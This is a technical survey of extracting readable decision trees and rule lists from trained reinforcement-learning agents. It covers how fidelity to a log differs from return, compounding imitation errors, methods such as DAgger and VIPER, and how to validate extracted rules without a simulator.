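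That structure led Engelhardt and colleagues to their simplified policy, which follows the pole's lean when the pole turns slowly and counters the turning when it turns fast. It is simpler than the policy they had written themselves and needs no record of the previous action. Derived from the agent's log, it also performed better, averaging 499 steps in the 500-step version of CartPole, compared with 488 for their original. Both averages exceed the 475 steps needed to solve the task, so the gain is small.

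The experiment also shows why return is a weak test of an explanation. The handwritten policy and the PPO agent both scored a perfect 200 in the shorter version, although they followed different rules. A tree that scores 200 could faithfully copy either one, or neither. In the 2023 follow-up, the researchers treat comparing returns as a way to measure fidelity in the states that matter for success. That is reasonable if the tree is meant to replace the agent. Someone who wants to know why the agent pushed left at a particular moment also needs to know how often the tree and the agent choose the same action.

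### Seven tasks at ten depths

The follow-up extended the test to seven tasks. For each task, Engelhardt and colleagues collected 30,000 samples from the agent's episodes, fitted CART trees with one to ten levels, and ran every tree for 100 episodes. They repeated the experiment ten times with different seeds. The table gives the smallest depth at which the average return reached the solved threshold, and the smallest at which it exceeded the agent's own.

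| Task | State variables | Solved threshold | Depth needed to solve | Depth needed to beat the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | −100 | 1 | 3 |
| CartPole (500 steps) | 4 | 475 | 3 | 5 |
| MountainCar | 2 | −110 | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous MountainCar | 2 | 90 | 1 | none up to 10 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 5 | 840 | none up to 10 | none up to 10 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | none up to 10 | none up to 10 |
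| Pendulum | 3 | −170 | none up to 10 | none up to 10 |

In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-part arm upwards by applying torque at a joint. In CartPole-SwingUp, it must swing the pole up before the usual balancing task, and in LunarLander, it must land softly using three engines.

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of a task's difficulty. A tree with one test and two possible actions was enough for Acrobot, which has six state variables, but ten levels of tests were not enough for Pendulum, which has three. A ten-level tree can have over a thousand rules, so for the three unsolved tasks the method produced neither a competent controller nor a readable explanation.

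The thresholds make these results look more clear-cut than they are. As the researchers point out, "none up to 10" could describe a tree that narrowly missed the threshold. CartPole-SwingUp and Pendulum have no official thresholds, so the researchers watched episodes and chose values that corresponded to a quick and stable swing-up. Reaching a threshold also doesn't mean matching the agent. The one-test Acrobot tree solved the task, but outperforming the agent took a tree with three levels.

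A tree that outperforms its agent must choose different actions in some states. The researchers attribute the better performance to the tree's simplicity, since a small tree cannot copy every quirk of the network and some of those quirks are mistakes.

The 2023 study's results for CART on recorded episodes come closest to what an investigator with only a log could obtain. The fitting used no simulator, and the researchers describe choosing the best of ten candidates by return for oblique trees only. But they found the "depth needed" by running the trees, which such an investigator could not do. When they used the simulator to add states that the trees themselves had visited, CART solved one of its three previously unsolved tasks, Pendulum, at seven levels, but still failed on CartPole-SwingUp and LunarLander.

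### Trees from other agents

Engelhardt and colleagues chose one successful type of agent for each task. Stieger (2025) tested a much wider range of agents in his master's thesis at TU Wien, *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. He trained 50 DQN agents and 50 PPO agents on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. He then fitted CART trees to the states and actions in the agents' recorded episodes and scored the trees in the simulator.

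Many of the agents had not learned their task properly, so Stieger compared ways of selecting them. He preferred to keep agents that had solved ten test episodes in a row during training. Trees with five levels of tests, fitted to 100 recorded episodes, performed as follows.

| Task | PPO agents kept | DQN agents kept | Tree's mean return | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (500 steps) | 50 | 50 | 421 | 72% |
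| MountainCar | 14 | 8 | −110 | 74% |
| LunarLander | 40 | 26 | −341 | 1% |

Without the selection, the MountainCar trees averaged −149 and solved 29% of episodes. That drop need not mean the trees were poor copies, because a faithful copy of an agent that cannot climb the hill will also fail. On LunarLander, selection made no difference. Even when Stieger kept only agents whose average return passed the solved threshold after training, their trees averaged −406 and solved no episodes. These trees failed to land although the agents they copied could, which agrees with the 2023 result.

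The CartPole figure is lower than the earlier studies would suggest, and the type of agent explains much of the difference. Trees with three to five levels solved more than 80% of episodes when fitted to episodes from PPO agents but succeeded much less often when fitted to episodes from DQN agents, although all 50 DQN agents had also passed the ten-episode test. Two agents can perform a task about equally well even though one is much harder to describe with a small tree. Engelhardt and colleagues used PPO for CartPole because DQN failed in their training runs, so their three-level result applies to an agent that was probably easy to imitate.

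Stieger also varied the size of the log, from 10 to 1,000 episodes, for the DQN agents on CartPole. Trees with ten or more levels kept improving as the log grew. Trees with three or four levels did best with about 50 episodes and got worse with more. Discovering this decline required a simulator. Stieger calls it overfitting, which is doubtful because overfitting normally shrinks as data accumulates. More likely, a small tree can describe only some states well, and the tree that fits a large log best is not always the one that keeps the pole up.

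The main purpose of the thesis was to improve on CART by giving some rows more influence than others. One variant replaces the row counts in the Gini formula with the agent's confidence in its actions:

H = 1 − Σ (cₖ / C)²

Here cₖ is the total confidence over the rows with action k, and C is the total over all rows. For a PPO agent, confidence is the probability of the most likely action. For a DQN agent, Stieger calculated a similar probability from the agent's reward estimates. A second variant gives more weight to rows where the agent was unsure, to focus on the boundaries between actions. A third uses the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the output.

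All three variants would need access to the network or a more detailed log, because a plain state-action log contains neither probabilities nor gradients. In most cases, none of them outperformed plain CART, so an investigator with only a plain log loses little. However, the weighted trees solved the tasks more consistently when Stieger allowed only very few levels.

### CART with help from the simulator

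*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares CART with another method that produces readable rules. This method turns a trained agent into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. For control tasks such as CartPole, the program is an ordered list of if-then clauses, and the first clause that matches the current state determines the action. The resolution setting controls how many intervals the program uses for each state variable. Higher resolutions give finer distinctions and longer lists.

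On CartPole, CART trees outscored the logic programs by 78.5 points of return (95% interval 66.0 to 90.6) across 15 PPO agents trained with different seeds, and the tree scored higher for every agent. The 78.5 figure is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Garrido-Merchán ran every policy on the same 300 starting conditions, so neither method had easier starts.

Garrido-Merchán trained these trees with DAgger (dataset aggregation). Like the ten-round method in Engelhardt and colleagues' 2023 paper, DAgger runs the trees in the simulator and adds the states they reach to the training data, labelled with the actions the agent would take there. He therefore used the simulator to collect data as well as to score the results. The comparison is good evidence that trees suit this task better than ordered lists, but it does not measure how well CART performs when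 trained only on recorded episodes.

The margin also depends on his averaging over six resolutions. The coarsest lists, with about nine clauses, scored only around 210. At the highest resolution, with about 120 clauses, the lists averaged 479.6. Since no CartPole policy can score above 500, the trees' lead there cannot have been much more than 20 points. The trees' advantage is therefore largest where the lists are short enough to read.

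On Acrobot, CART led by 15.0 points, with an interval from 11.7 to 28.2. Garrido-Merchán describes this as the boundary between a loss and a tie for his method, although CART was again ahead for all 15 agents. His explanation for both results is that a tree uses each upper test for many rules, whereas a list must repeat the condition in every clause that needs it. To check whether badly placed thresholds had hurt the lists, he replaced the lists' thresholds with ones chosen by Gini impurity, but this did not close the gap on average.

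The study tested fitting without extra states only for the lists, not for CART. On Acrobot, lists fitted only to the agent's own states did almost as well as lists trained with DAgger. On CartPole, the extra states clearly helped. On LunarLander, they were essential. The lists scored between −467 and −240 without them, depending on resolution, and reached 155 with them at the highest resolution, compared with 221 for the agent. The order of difficulty is the same as for Engelhardt and colleagues' trees, and the LunarLander returns without extra states are close to those of Stieger's trees. Rules fitted to recorded episodes therefore seem to perform poorly on LunarLander whether they are trees or lists.

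A separate experiment shows how much CART's success can depend on what the log records. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Garrido-Merchán fitted one set of CART trees to the absolute coordinates of the agent and the objects, and another to features that describe the objects relative to the agent, such as whether the agent is facing the key.

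| Features | Median number of leaves | Return on the 8×8 training grid | Return on a 6×6 grid | Return on a 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates | 359 | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative to the agent | 17 | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.968 |

The agent scored 0.966 on the training grid. The trees with relative features also chose the agent's action in about 98.7% of held-out states, so the evidence here covers both return and fidelity. The coordinate trees had learned positions that meant something different on a grid of another size.

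Part of the improvement comes from the features. Garrido-Merchán gave these trees the same features as his logic program, including the next move along the shortest path to an object. A rule such as "take the next step towards the key" is short because the route is computed before the tree is fitted. An investigator who adds such a feature to a log should explain how it works alongside the rules, because the rules alone are only part of the explanation. The DoorKey trees came from the same pipeline as the others, which queries the agent beyond a fixed log.

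### A building controller without its simulator

In the second part of his thesis, Stieger studies a PPO agent that other researchers had trained to control heating and ventilation in a simulated office building with several zones. The agent received 37 inputs, including temperatures, humidity, carbon dioxide levels, airflow and power consumption. Stieger had no access to the simulation, so he could not collect new episodes or measure how much energy a set of rules would use.

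Stieger looked for the inputs that mattered most, because a building with fewer sensors would be cheaper to equip. A fitted tree gives one estimate of a variable's importance, the sum of the weighted impurity decreases from all the tests that use it. Stieger combined this with an estimate based on the network's gradients, and on the standard control tasks the combination had been more reliable than either estimate alone. The tree's estimate can be computed from a log alone, but the gradients require access to the trained network, though not to a simulator.

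Carbon dioxide was the dominant predictor of the agent's decisions. This makes physical sense because people exhale it, so its level indicates how many are in a room. Stieger removed more than 70% of the 37 sensors, and the reduced model still behaved very similarly to the original.

This is weaker evidence than Cho and Park had for their cooling rules, which they could test for energy use. Similar decisions suggest similar comfort and consumption, but Stieger could not confirm either without the simulation. The original agent may also still have used the other 26 or more inputs. Sensor readings in the same building tend to rise and fall together, so a model can often reconstruct a missing reading from the others. If a window were left open or a sensor failed, the readings might stop moving together, and the original agent and the reduced model could then make different decisions.

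## Why can a tree that matches the log fail when it acts?

Fidelity to a log is an average over the states that the agent visited. When a tree acts, its return depends on the states it visits itself, which can be very different because every action affects what comes next. For example, Garrido-Merchán fitted rule lists for LunarLander to recorded episodes at six levels of detail. The more detailed lists agreed with the agent in more of the held-out states, but the lists crashed the lander at every level.

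Four problems can cause this kind of failure. A competent agent's log contains far too many rows from a few kinds of state and none from states the agent avoids. The tree's mistakes then lead it into those missing states. When two features always change together in the log, CART also cannot identify which one the agent was using.

### Crowded states and missing states

A good pole-balancing agent soon steadies the pole and keeps it upright, so the pole hardly moves in most rows of the log. Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) point out that these repeated rows add little information and overshadow the rows that matter for completing an episode.

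CART can miss a rare but essential rule because it chooses the test that lowers weighted impurity the most. Suppose a log has 30,000 rows, half "left" and half "right", including 300 rows from near-falls in which the agent always pushed left. A test that isolates exactly those 300 rows lowers the weighted impurity by about 0.005. A test that splits the log into two equal halves, with 56% lefts in one and 44% in the other, lowers it by about 0.007, so CART chooses the second test. In a tree with only a few levels, the rule for near-falls may never appear, even though the pole falls without it.

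An investigator with only a log can reduce this problem by dropping some rows from the crowded regions or giving those rows less weight. ORCAID, the method by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, does something similar by grouping the visited states into clusters and treating every cluster centre equally, however many rows surround it.

Reweighting the log cannot add states that are missing from it. A successful agent has learned to avoid bad states, so its log contains no examples of recovering from them. In Pendulum, the agent swings the pole up quickly and then holds it in a small region around upright. Engelhardt and colleagues found that a tree fitted to such near-perfect episodes chose wrong actions outside that region. Each leaf covers every state that passes its tests, so the tree always outputs an action, even where no logged row supports it.

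Recording the same agent for longer mostly adds rows for states the log already covers well. The researchers also tried collecting states while the agent was still training, when it probably visited bad states more often. They labelled these states with the fully trained agent's actions and fitted trees to them in several rounds, without success. This suggests that adding varied states is not enough unless they resemble those the tree will reach.

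### How small errors add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when a program learns to imitate recorded decisions and then acts on its own, the loss from its errors can grow with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose an episode has T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the tree disagrees with the agent at step t while the agent is in control. If the average of these probabilities is ε, they add up to Tε. Now suppose the tree is in control and, for simplicity, that both policies are deterministic.

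1. Until its first disagreement, the tree takes the same actions as the agent and therefore visits the same states. The probability that the first disagreement happens at step t is at most εₜ.
2. From then on, the tree may be in states that the agent never visited, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case, step t and every later step each cost 1 more than they would have cost the agent. That adds T − t + 1, which is at most T.
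3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and adding over all steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin.

In the 200-step version of CartPole, if a tree disagrees with the agent in 1% of states, the bound on its lost return is T²ε = 200² × 0.01 = 400. The maximum return is 200, so the tree could lose all of it without violating the bound. Using the exact number of remaining steps, with the errors spread evenly over the episode, lowers the bound only to 201, which is still above the maximum return.

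A less pessimistic calculation still gives a large loss. If disagreements occurred independently with probability 1% at each step, only 13% of episodes would contain none. If the first disagreement also ruined the rest of the episode, the tree would lose 114 of its 200 points on average. A wrong push does less damage in real CartPole, because the next few pushes can usually correct it.

Some problems do behave almost as badly as the bound suggests. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training, the program always receives the correct previous item, and it errs with probability ε. In use, it receives its own previous output, so one mistake makes the following outputs wrong too. The expected number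 of mistakes over T items is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 1% and T = 200, this comes to about 76 mistakes. Without the feedback, there would be two.

The same paper shows when the tree's extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Suppose the agent took over immediately after a wrong action, and let u be the most that the wrong action could then add to the total cost. The extra cost of using the tree is at most uTε. With u = 5, a 1% error rate over 200 steps adds at most 10 points to the total cost. But ε is the error rate in the states that the tree itself visits, which an investigator cannot measure from the agent's log. And if a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

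Garrido-Merchán's results on three control tasks fit this account. Extra states helped his lists least on Acrobot, which he describes as locally self-correcting, and most on LunarLander, where a mistake near the ground can crash the lander. But compounding errors only partly explain the LunarLander result. Even the most detailed lists were poor copies of the agent to begin with, agreeing with it in only about 78% of held-out states.

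### Pricing each disagreement

Many agents learn to maximise discounted reward, which counts later rewards less. For this case, Garrido-Merchán proves that

J(agent) − J(tree) ≤ 2Rmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected discounted return, γ is the discount factor, and Rmax is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The error rate ε is the share of the agent's state visits where the tree would choose a different action, with later visits counting less. He proves the bound for rule lists, but the proof holds for any deterministic policy, including a tree.

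This bound has the same structure as T²ε, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the episode length T. That factor is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 100 when γ = 0.99. It appears twice because one factor comes from adding up all the visits and the other from the largest loss a single disagreement can cause.

This bound is uninformative too. In CartPole, Rmax is 1, so an error rate of 1% at γ = 0.99 bounds the loss at 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200, although the discounted return cannot exceed 100. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the tree could disagree with the agent in no more than one state in 2,000.

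The main reason is that the bound charges every disagreement the highest possible price, even where either action would do. Garrido-Merchán replaces that price with the actual one. Let A(s) be the *advantage* of the agent's action in state s. This is the amount by which the tree's expected return from s would change if the tree took the agent's action once and then went back to its own rules. The difference in return is then exactly

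J(agent) − J(tree) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) · A(s)

The sum runs over the states where the tree and the agent disagree, and d(s) is the share of the agent's discounted visits to state s. Replacing each A(s) with its absolute value gives an upper limit on the size of the difference. He calls this limit the advantage-gap certificate. If the tree disagrees in 1% of visits and the average absolute advantage there is 0.05, the certificate is 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05. The earlier bound is 200 for the same error rate when Rmax is 1.

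He tested both bounds in KeyDoor, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Rule lists extracted from 15 fully trained agents disagreed with the agents in about 5% of visits and achieved a return 0.073 higher. The worst-case bound on this difference was about 990. The certificate equalled the difference exactly because the list's action was at least as good as the agent's wherever they disagreed, so no gains and losses cancelled out. For lists extracted from agents whose training he had cut short, the certificate was looser, at 0.739 against an actual difference of 0.366.

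To compute the certificate, Garrido-Merchán needed the probability of every possible next state, all the rewards, the distribution of starting states and a complete list of reachable states, of which KeyDoor has 16,944. A simulator alone does not provide all of this. Anyone with this information can also calculate the tree's return directly, but the certificate is still useful because it shows which disagreements reduce the return substantially and which hardly matter. From a log alone, an investigator can find the recorded states in which the tree disagrees, but cannot calculate in this way how much each disagreement reduces the return.

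### Separating the causes

Engelhardt and colleagues compared three ways of collecting states for their trees: recording the agent's episodes, querying the agent at random points in a box around those episodes, and adding states that the trees visited in the simulator over ten rounds. Each method supplied 30,000 samples, so the results differ because of where the samples came from. The table shows the smallest depth at which the trees solved each task.

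| Task | Oblique, logged episodes | Oblique, box queries | Oblique, iteration | CART, iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | none up to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole (500 steps) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | none up to 10 | none up to 10 | 7 | none up to 10 |
| LunarLander | none up to 10 | 2 | 2 | none up to 10 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Continuous MountainCar | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
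| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The clearest result is for LunarLander, where oblique trees fitted to logged episodes failed at every depth, but with box queries two levels of tests, or at most four rules, were enough. The researchers drew the box samples without running any tree. The main obstacle for oblique trees on this task was therefore that the log covered too few states, and the agent could supply actions for the missing ones.

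On the same task, CART failed at all ten depths even with the better data from iteration, so the form of the tree's tests matters too. Garrido-Merchán proves a related result for rules whose thresholds form a grid with B intervals per variable. A diagonal boundary that depends on all d variables crosses roughly B^(d−1) cells of the grid, and the best achievable error shrinks only in proportion to 1/B. With LunarLander's eight variables, halving the error would take about 2⁷, or 128, times as many boundary cells. CART can place its thresholds more freely, but it has the same difficulty with diagonal boundaries.

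On Pendulum, both factors had a moderate effect. Oblique trees needed fewer levels when the data covered more states, and they needed fewer levels than CART trees when both used iteration.

Box queries can also make trees worse. On MountainCar, they raised the required depth from three to five. Engelhardt and colleagues attribute this to the patches of odd actions, mentioned earlier, in regions the agent never enters. Training gave the agent little reason to act well there, but trees fitted to the box samples copy its actions anyway. On Acrobot, a tree with a single test was enough when fitted to logged episodes, but trees fitted to box samples failed at every depth. Engelhardt and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible reason is that four of Acrobot's six variables are the sines and cosines of two angles, so a box can easily contain physically impossible combinations.

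Iteration avoids such states because it only adds states that a tree has reached. With oblique trees, it did at least as well as the other methods on every task. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers picked the best of ten oblique trees by return in the simulator. Iteration repeated this selection in 11 rounds, counting the initial fit, and kept the best tree overall, so it had 110 candidates. Some of its lead may come from having more candidates. The number of candidates cannot explain the success of box queries on LunarLander, because box queries and logged episodes each had ten.

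Engelhardt and colleagues write that they have "no direct proof" of why iteration works with oblique trees when logged episodes do not. They suggest that iteration corrects the tree in regions missing from the log and in crowded regions where its first version performs badly.

### What DAgger, VIPER and ORCAID need beyond a log

The iterative 2023 method closely resembles Ross and colleagues' DAgger, but it collects new states with the best tree so far, whereas DAgger uses the latest tree. In early rounds, DAgger can also let the agent take over for a random share of the steps, which reduces the time spent in irrelevant states when the tree is poor. At the end, DAgger keeps the tree that does best in validation.

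DAgger therefore needs an environment to run the tree in and an agent or a person to label the new states. In one of the original experiments, a human player supplied the steering actions for a racing game.

The theory guarantees that enough rounds will produce a policy whose extra loss is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy of the allowed kind on all the states collected. If no tree of the allowed size and type can fit those states, ε stays large however many rounds there are, which is consistent with CART's failure on LunarLander. The proof also assumes a strongly convex measure of error, and CART's greedy search doesn't satisfy that assumption, so for trees the theorem gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

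VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues, adds weights to DAgger based on the agent's *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward that would follow each action. A state where all actions have similar Q-values gets little weight, because a mistake there loses little reward. A state where one action would be disastrous gets more. This directly counteracts the crowding of logs with easy states. Engelhardt and colleagues mention that VIPER found a CART tree with a single test and a perfect return on the shorter, 200-step version of CartPole.

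Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe VIPER as working only with agents that use Q-values. DQN agents use them, but PPO agents do not learn them directly. Applying VIPER to PPO agents, as Garrido-Merchán did, therefore requires a substitute for Q-values. VIPER's weights made little difference in his comparison. Its trees outscored his rule lists by 76.2 points on CartPole and 14.0 on Acrobot, slightly smaller margins than those of the CART trees trained with plain DAgger.

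ORCAID (July 2026) first adds random noise to the cluster centres described above and queries the agent for its action at each new point. With every continuous variable scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 was enough. The new states stay close to those the agent visits, whereas a box can consist mostly of unvisited space. For example, a box twice as wide as the visited region in each of eight variables has 256 times its volume. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reject sampling from the whole state space for this reason, although the box queries worked well on LunarLander. If a log already exists, the first stage of ORCAID only needs to query the agent. The full method then repeats the procedure in a DAgger loop, which requires running the extracted rules in the environment.

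| Method | Agent's actions in new states | Running the tree or rules | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART on a log | no | no | none |
| Box queries | yes | no | knowledge of which states are possible |
| Iteration (2023 study) | yes | yes | returns, to pick the best tree |
| DAgger | yes | yes | a validation measure, to pick the best policy |
| VIPER | yes | yes | Q-values or a substitute |
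| ORCAID | yes | yes, after the first stage | none |

### Features that move together

A tree can also fail because it relies on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes imitators that respond to something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of what causes them. Held-out data from the same source will not reveal the mistake, because the two still occur together there, but they may not when the imitator acts for itself. One sign of the mistake is that the imitator performs worse when given more information. In the paper's driving example, the model with less information is the one that correctly responds to a pedestrian.

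The problem is common when the inputs include the recent past. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies its most frequent form as the copycat problem, in which an imitator learns to repeat the expert's previous action. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) explains that successive actions in expert demonstrations are highly correlated, so copying the last one is usually right.

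Suppose a controller switches a valve between open and closed once every 50 steps on average. If the log has a column for the previous action, the rule "do the same as last time" matches 98% of the rows. It is wrong in every row where the controller switched the valve, and those are the rows that need explaining. A tree that used this rule to control the valve would keep it in its first position forever.

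The previous action can be a real cause of the next one, as in the handwritten CartPole policy that reversed its last push when the pole was nearly still. But a network cannot use its previous action if it has no memory and does not receive that action as an input. An investigator who knows the network's inputs can then leave the previous-action column out of the tree's training data. Knowing the inputs does not help when two of them are correlated, like the sensor readings in Stieger's office building.

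Running the imitator during training does not fully solve the problem either. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* added misleading inputs of this kind to standard control tasks. All the existing methods it tested failed, including GAIL, which learns by running the imitator in the environment. The paper's own method, which plans ahead while acting, was much more robust.

Finding out which of two linked features matters requires changing one without the other. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) does this with a simulated two-armed robot. Six irrelevant cubes always had the same colours and positions during training, but could differ in the test scenes. The version designed to resist causal confusion succeeded in 82% to 96% of trials, depending on the conditions. Nobody could have measured that robustness from the training recordings,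 because the cubes never changed in them.

An investigator who can query a trained network can run the same kind of test by changing one input, holding the others fixed and seeing whether the action changes. Box queries also break the links between features, because they draw each variable independently. An investigator with only a log can see that two columns are correlated but may not be able to tell which one the agent uses.

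The DoorKey experiment shows that even querying the agent may not help if all the queries come from the same setting. CART trees fitted to absolute coordinates on an 8×8 grid earned no reward on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" can stand for "the agent is past the door" on one grid and mean something else on another. Garrido-Merchán also fitted VIPER trees to the same coordinates. VIPER can query the agent and run its own trees, but it did so only on the 8×8 grid, where coordinates still indicate the agent's situation. Its coordinate trees had a median of 387 leaves, scored 0.505 on the training grid and also earned no reward on the other two.

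The coordinate trees already scored well below the agent's 0.966 on the training grid, so the change in grid size explains only part of their failure. With features relative to the agent, VIPER trees scored 0.969 on the training grid, 0.947 on the smaller grid and 0.979 on the larger one.

How closely the rules matched the agent on the training grid poorly predicted how well they would work on unseen grids. The trees with relative features matched the agent's action in about 98.7% of held-out states, while the logic program matched it in only 90.7%. Yet the program scored 0.947 and 0.988 on the unseen grids, about as well as the trees. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to the program's built-in route finder, which takes shortest paths, as the agent does, but doesn't choose the same action in every state.

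## How can extracted rules be checked without a simulator?

An investigator with only a log can measure how often a tree chooses the agent's action, how much evidence supports each rule, and whether a new state resembles any in the log. The return the tree would earn is much harder to estimate, and a log from a deterministic agent can usually give only a wide range.

### Holding out whole episodes

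A fair test of a tree uses rows that were left out of fitting. Holding out a random fifth of the log does not make the test fair, because consecutive steps are so alike that nearly every held-out row has an almost identical neighbour among the rows used for fitting. A deep tree can memorise that neighbour and predict the held-out row correctly without having found a general rule.

*Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) calls this problem neighbourhood bias and notes that studies often disregard it. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites a wind-speed study in which an inappropriate split changed the accuracy by 20.5%, and work on ship fuel consumption in which random splitting could change which model scored best. Using held-out scores to choose between a small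 tree and a large one could lead to the wrong choice for the same reason.

Extracted rules can be checked by assigning whole episodes to either fitting or testing, and rotating them so that each episode is used for testing once. A single split can mislead. In *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026), a study of infected cells, accuracy ranged from 87.7% to 93.9% depending on which row of wells was held out. Changing the random seed changed accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

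Some systems, such as a building's heating, run for years without natural episodes. The investigator can cut the log into long blocks and treat each block as an episode. Data at the edges of neighbouring blocks will still be similar, so *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024) recommends also leaving out enough data around each test point to make it independent of the rest. For a building, that could mean testing on one week and dropping a day or two on either side.

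### How many independent records a log contains

Even a correct split provides fewer independent tests than its row count suggests. If a tree misjudges one swing of the pole, it may get dozens of consecutive rows wrong for the same reason. Statisticians who survey several people in each household have a similar problem, and they correct for it with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

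Here m is the number of rows per episode, and ρ is the correlation between two rows from the same episode in whether the tree matches the agent. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the number of independent rows that would carry about as much information.

Suppose the test set has 20 episodes of 500 steps and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 10,000 rows give about as much information as 196 independent records. A measured fidelity of 95% then has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if the rows were independent.

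Adding episodes helps much more than lengthening them. With the same ρ, 40 episodes of 250 steps are equivalent to about 386 independent records, while 20 episodes of any length are equivalent to at most 200.

An investigator can avoid estimating ρ by calculating fidelity separately for each test episode. In the example, these scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Dividing that by the square root of 20 gives the same standard error of 1.6.

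### Comparing fidelity with a baseline

As the valve example showed, a tree can score well by always predicting the most common action, so a fidelity score should be compared with the score of such a tree. This baseline is 90% in the invented results below, which cover 1,000 test rows from a heating and cooling controller.

| Agent's action | Rows | Rows where the tree agrees | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
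| Do nothing | 900 | 880 | 98% |
| Heat | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Cool | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The tree's overall fidelity is 94%, which closes only 40% of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement. The last column gives the *recall* for each action, the share of the agent's uses of that action that the tree reproduces. By this measure, the tree mostly fails to explain when the controller cools. *Precision*, the share of the tree's "cool" answers that match the agent, is also worth checking, because a rule that fires too often can have high recall and low precision.

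Rules can match an agent in most logged states and still miss most uses of a rare action. This evidently happened with Terra and colleagues' simplest rules for MountainCar, which matched the agent in 87.9% of the logged states but had an average recall of only 62.7%. A more detailed set of rules raised both figures to 91.6%.

In extreme cases, the baseline is perfect. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted decision trees and regression formulas to agents trained on two Atari games and LunarLander. One agent chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man, so every surrogate matched it, and the paper rightly treats that comparison as uninformative.

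Exact agreement is too strict a test for a continuous action such as a torque. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared error on test data instead. The corresponding baseline is the error from always predicting the agent's average action.

### Evidence for each rule

A tree with high overall fidelity can still contain rules that rest on very little evidence. A report should therefore give each leaf's record count and its purity, the share of those records in which the agent took the leaf's action. Qian and colleagues report both. One leaf in their Ms. Pac-Man tree for a PPO agent covers 76,141 records with a purity of 99.7%.

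The number of distinct episodes is just as important, because hundreds of rows may come from one unusual episode. Suppose a leaf is pure but its rows come from only ten episodes. If we treat each episode as one independent record, ten successes out of ten are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Leaf purity is also overstated in the fitting data, because CART chose the thresholds to make those leaves pure. Recalculating purity on the test episodes gives a fairer figure. If no test row reaches a leaf, the investigator should mark that leaf's rule as untested.

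These figures must be measured on the tree that the reader sees. Qian and colleagues draw their trees with three levels for legibility, but they report the fidelity and return of the full trees, which may have far more rules. A reader therefore cannot judge from these scores how well the printed rules describe the agent.

### Choosing the depth

To choose a tree depth from the log, an investigator can fit trees of several depths, test each depth on different held-out episodes in turn, and compare the average scores. The invented results below show a typical pattern.

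| Levels of tests | Maximum number of rules | Fidelity in fitting episodes | Fidelity in test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 93% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 95% | 92.0% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

A tree with ten levels scores best on the fitting episodes, but one with six scores best on the test episodes. A common rule of thumb is to take the smallest tree that scores within one standard error of the best. If the standard error is one percentage point, the cutoff is 91.3%, so three levels are enough, which gives at most eight rules instead of 64.

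The chosen tree's score is biased slightly upward because the same episodes were used to help select it. A final set of episodes not used for training or selection gives a less biased estimate. Held-out fidelity also can't be used to identify the tree depth with the highest return.

The acceptable size of a tree also depends on how people will use it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separates the effort of working out one action, estimated by the time a program takes to compute it, from the effort of reading the whole policy, estimated by the program's size. A large tree can still compute an action quickly because each decision follows only one path. An operator checking a single alarm may therefore be able to use a tree that would be too long for an auditor who has to approve every rule.

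### Flagging states outside the log

A CART tree returns a prediction for every state, so the investigator has to record separately where the logged data support those predictions. One way is to store, for each leaf, the lowest and highest value of each feature among the rows that reached it.

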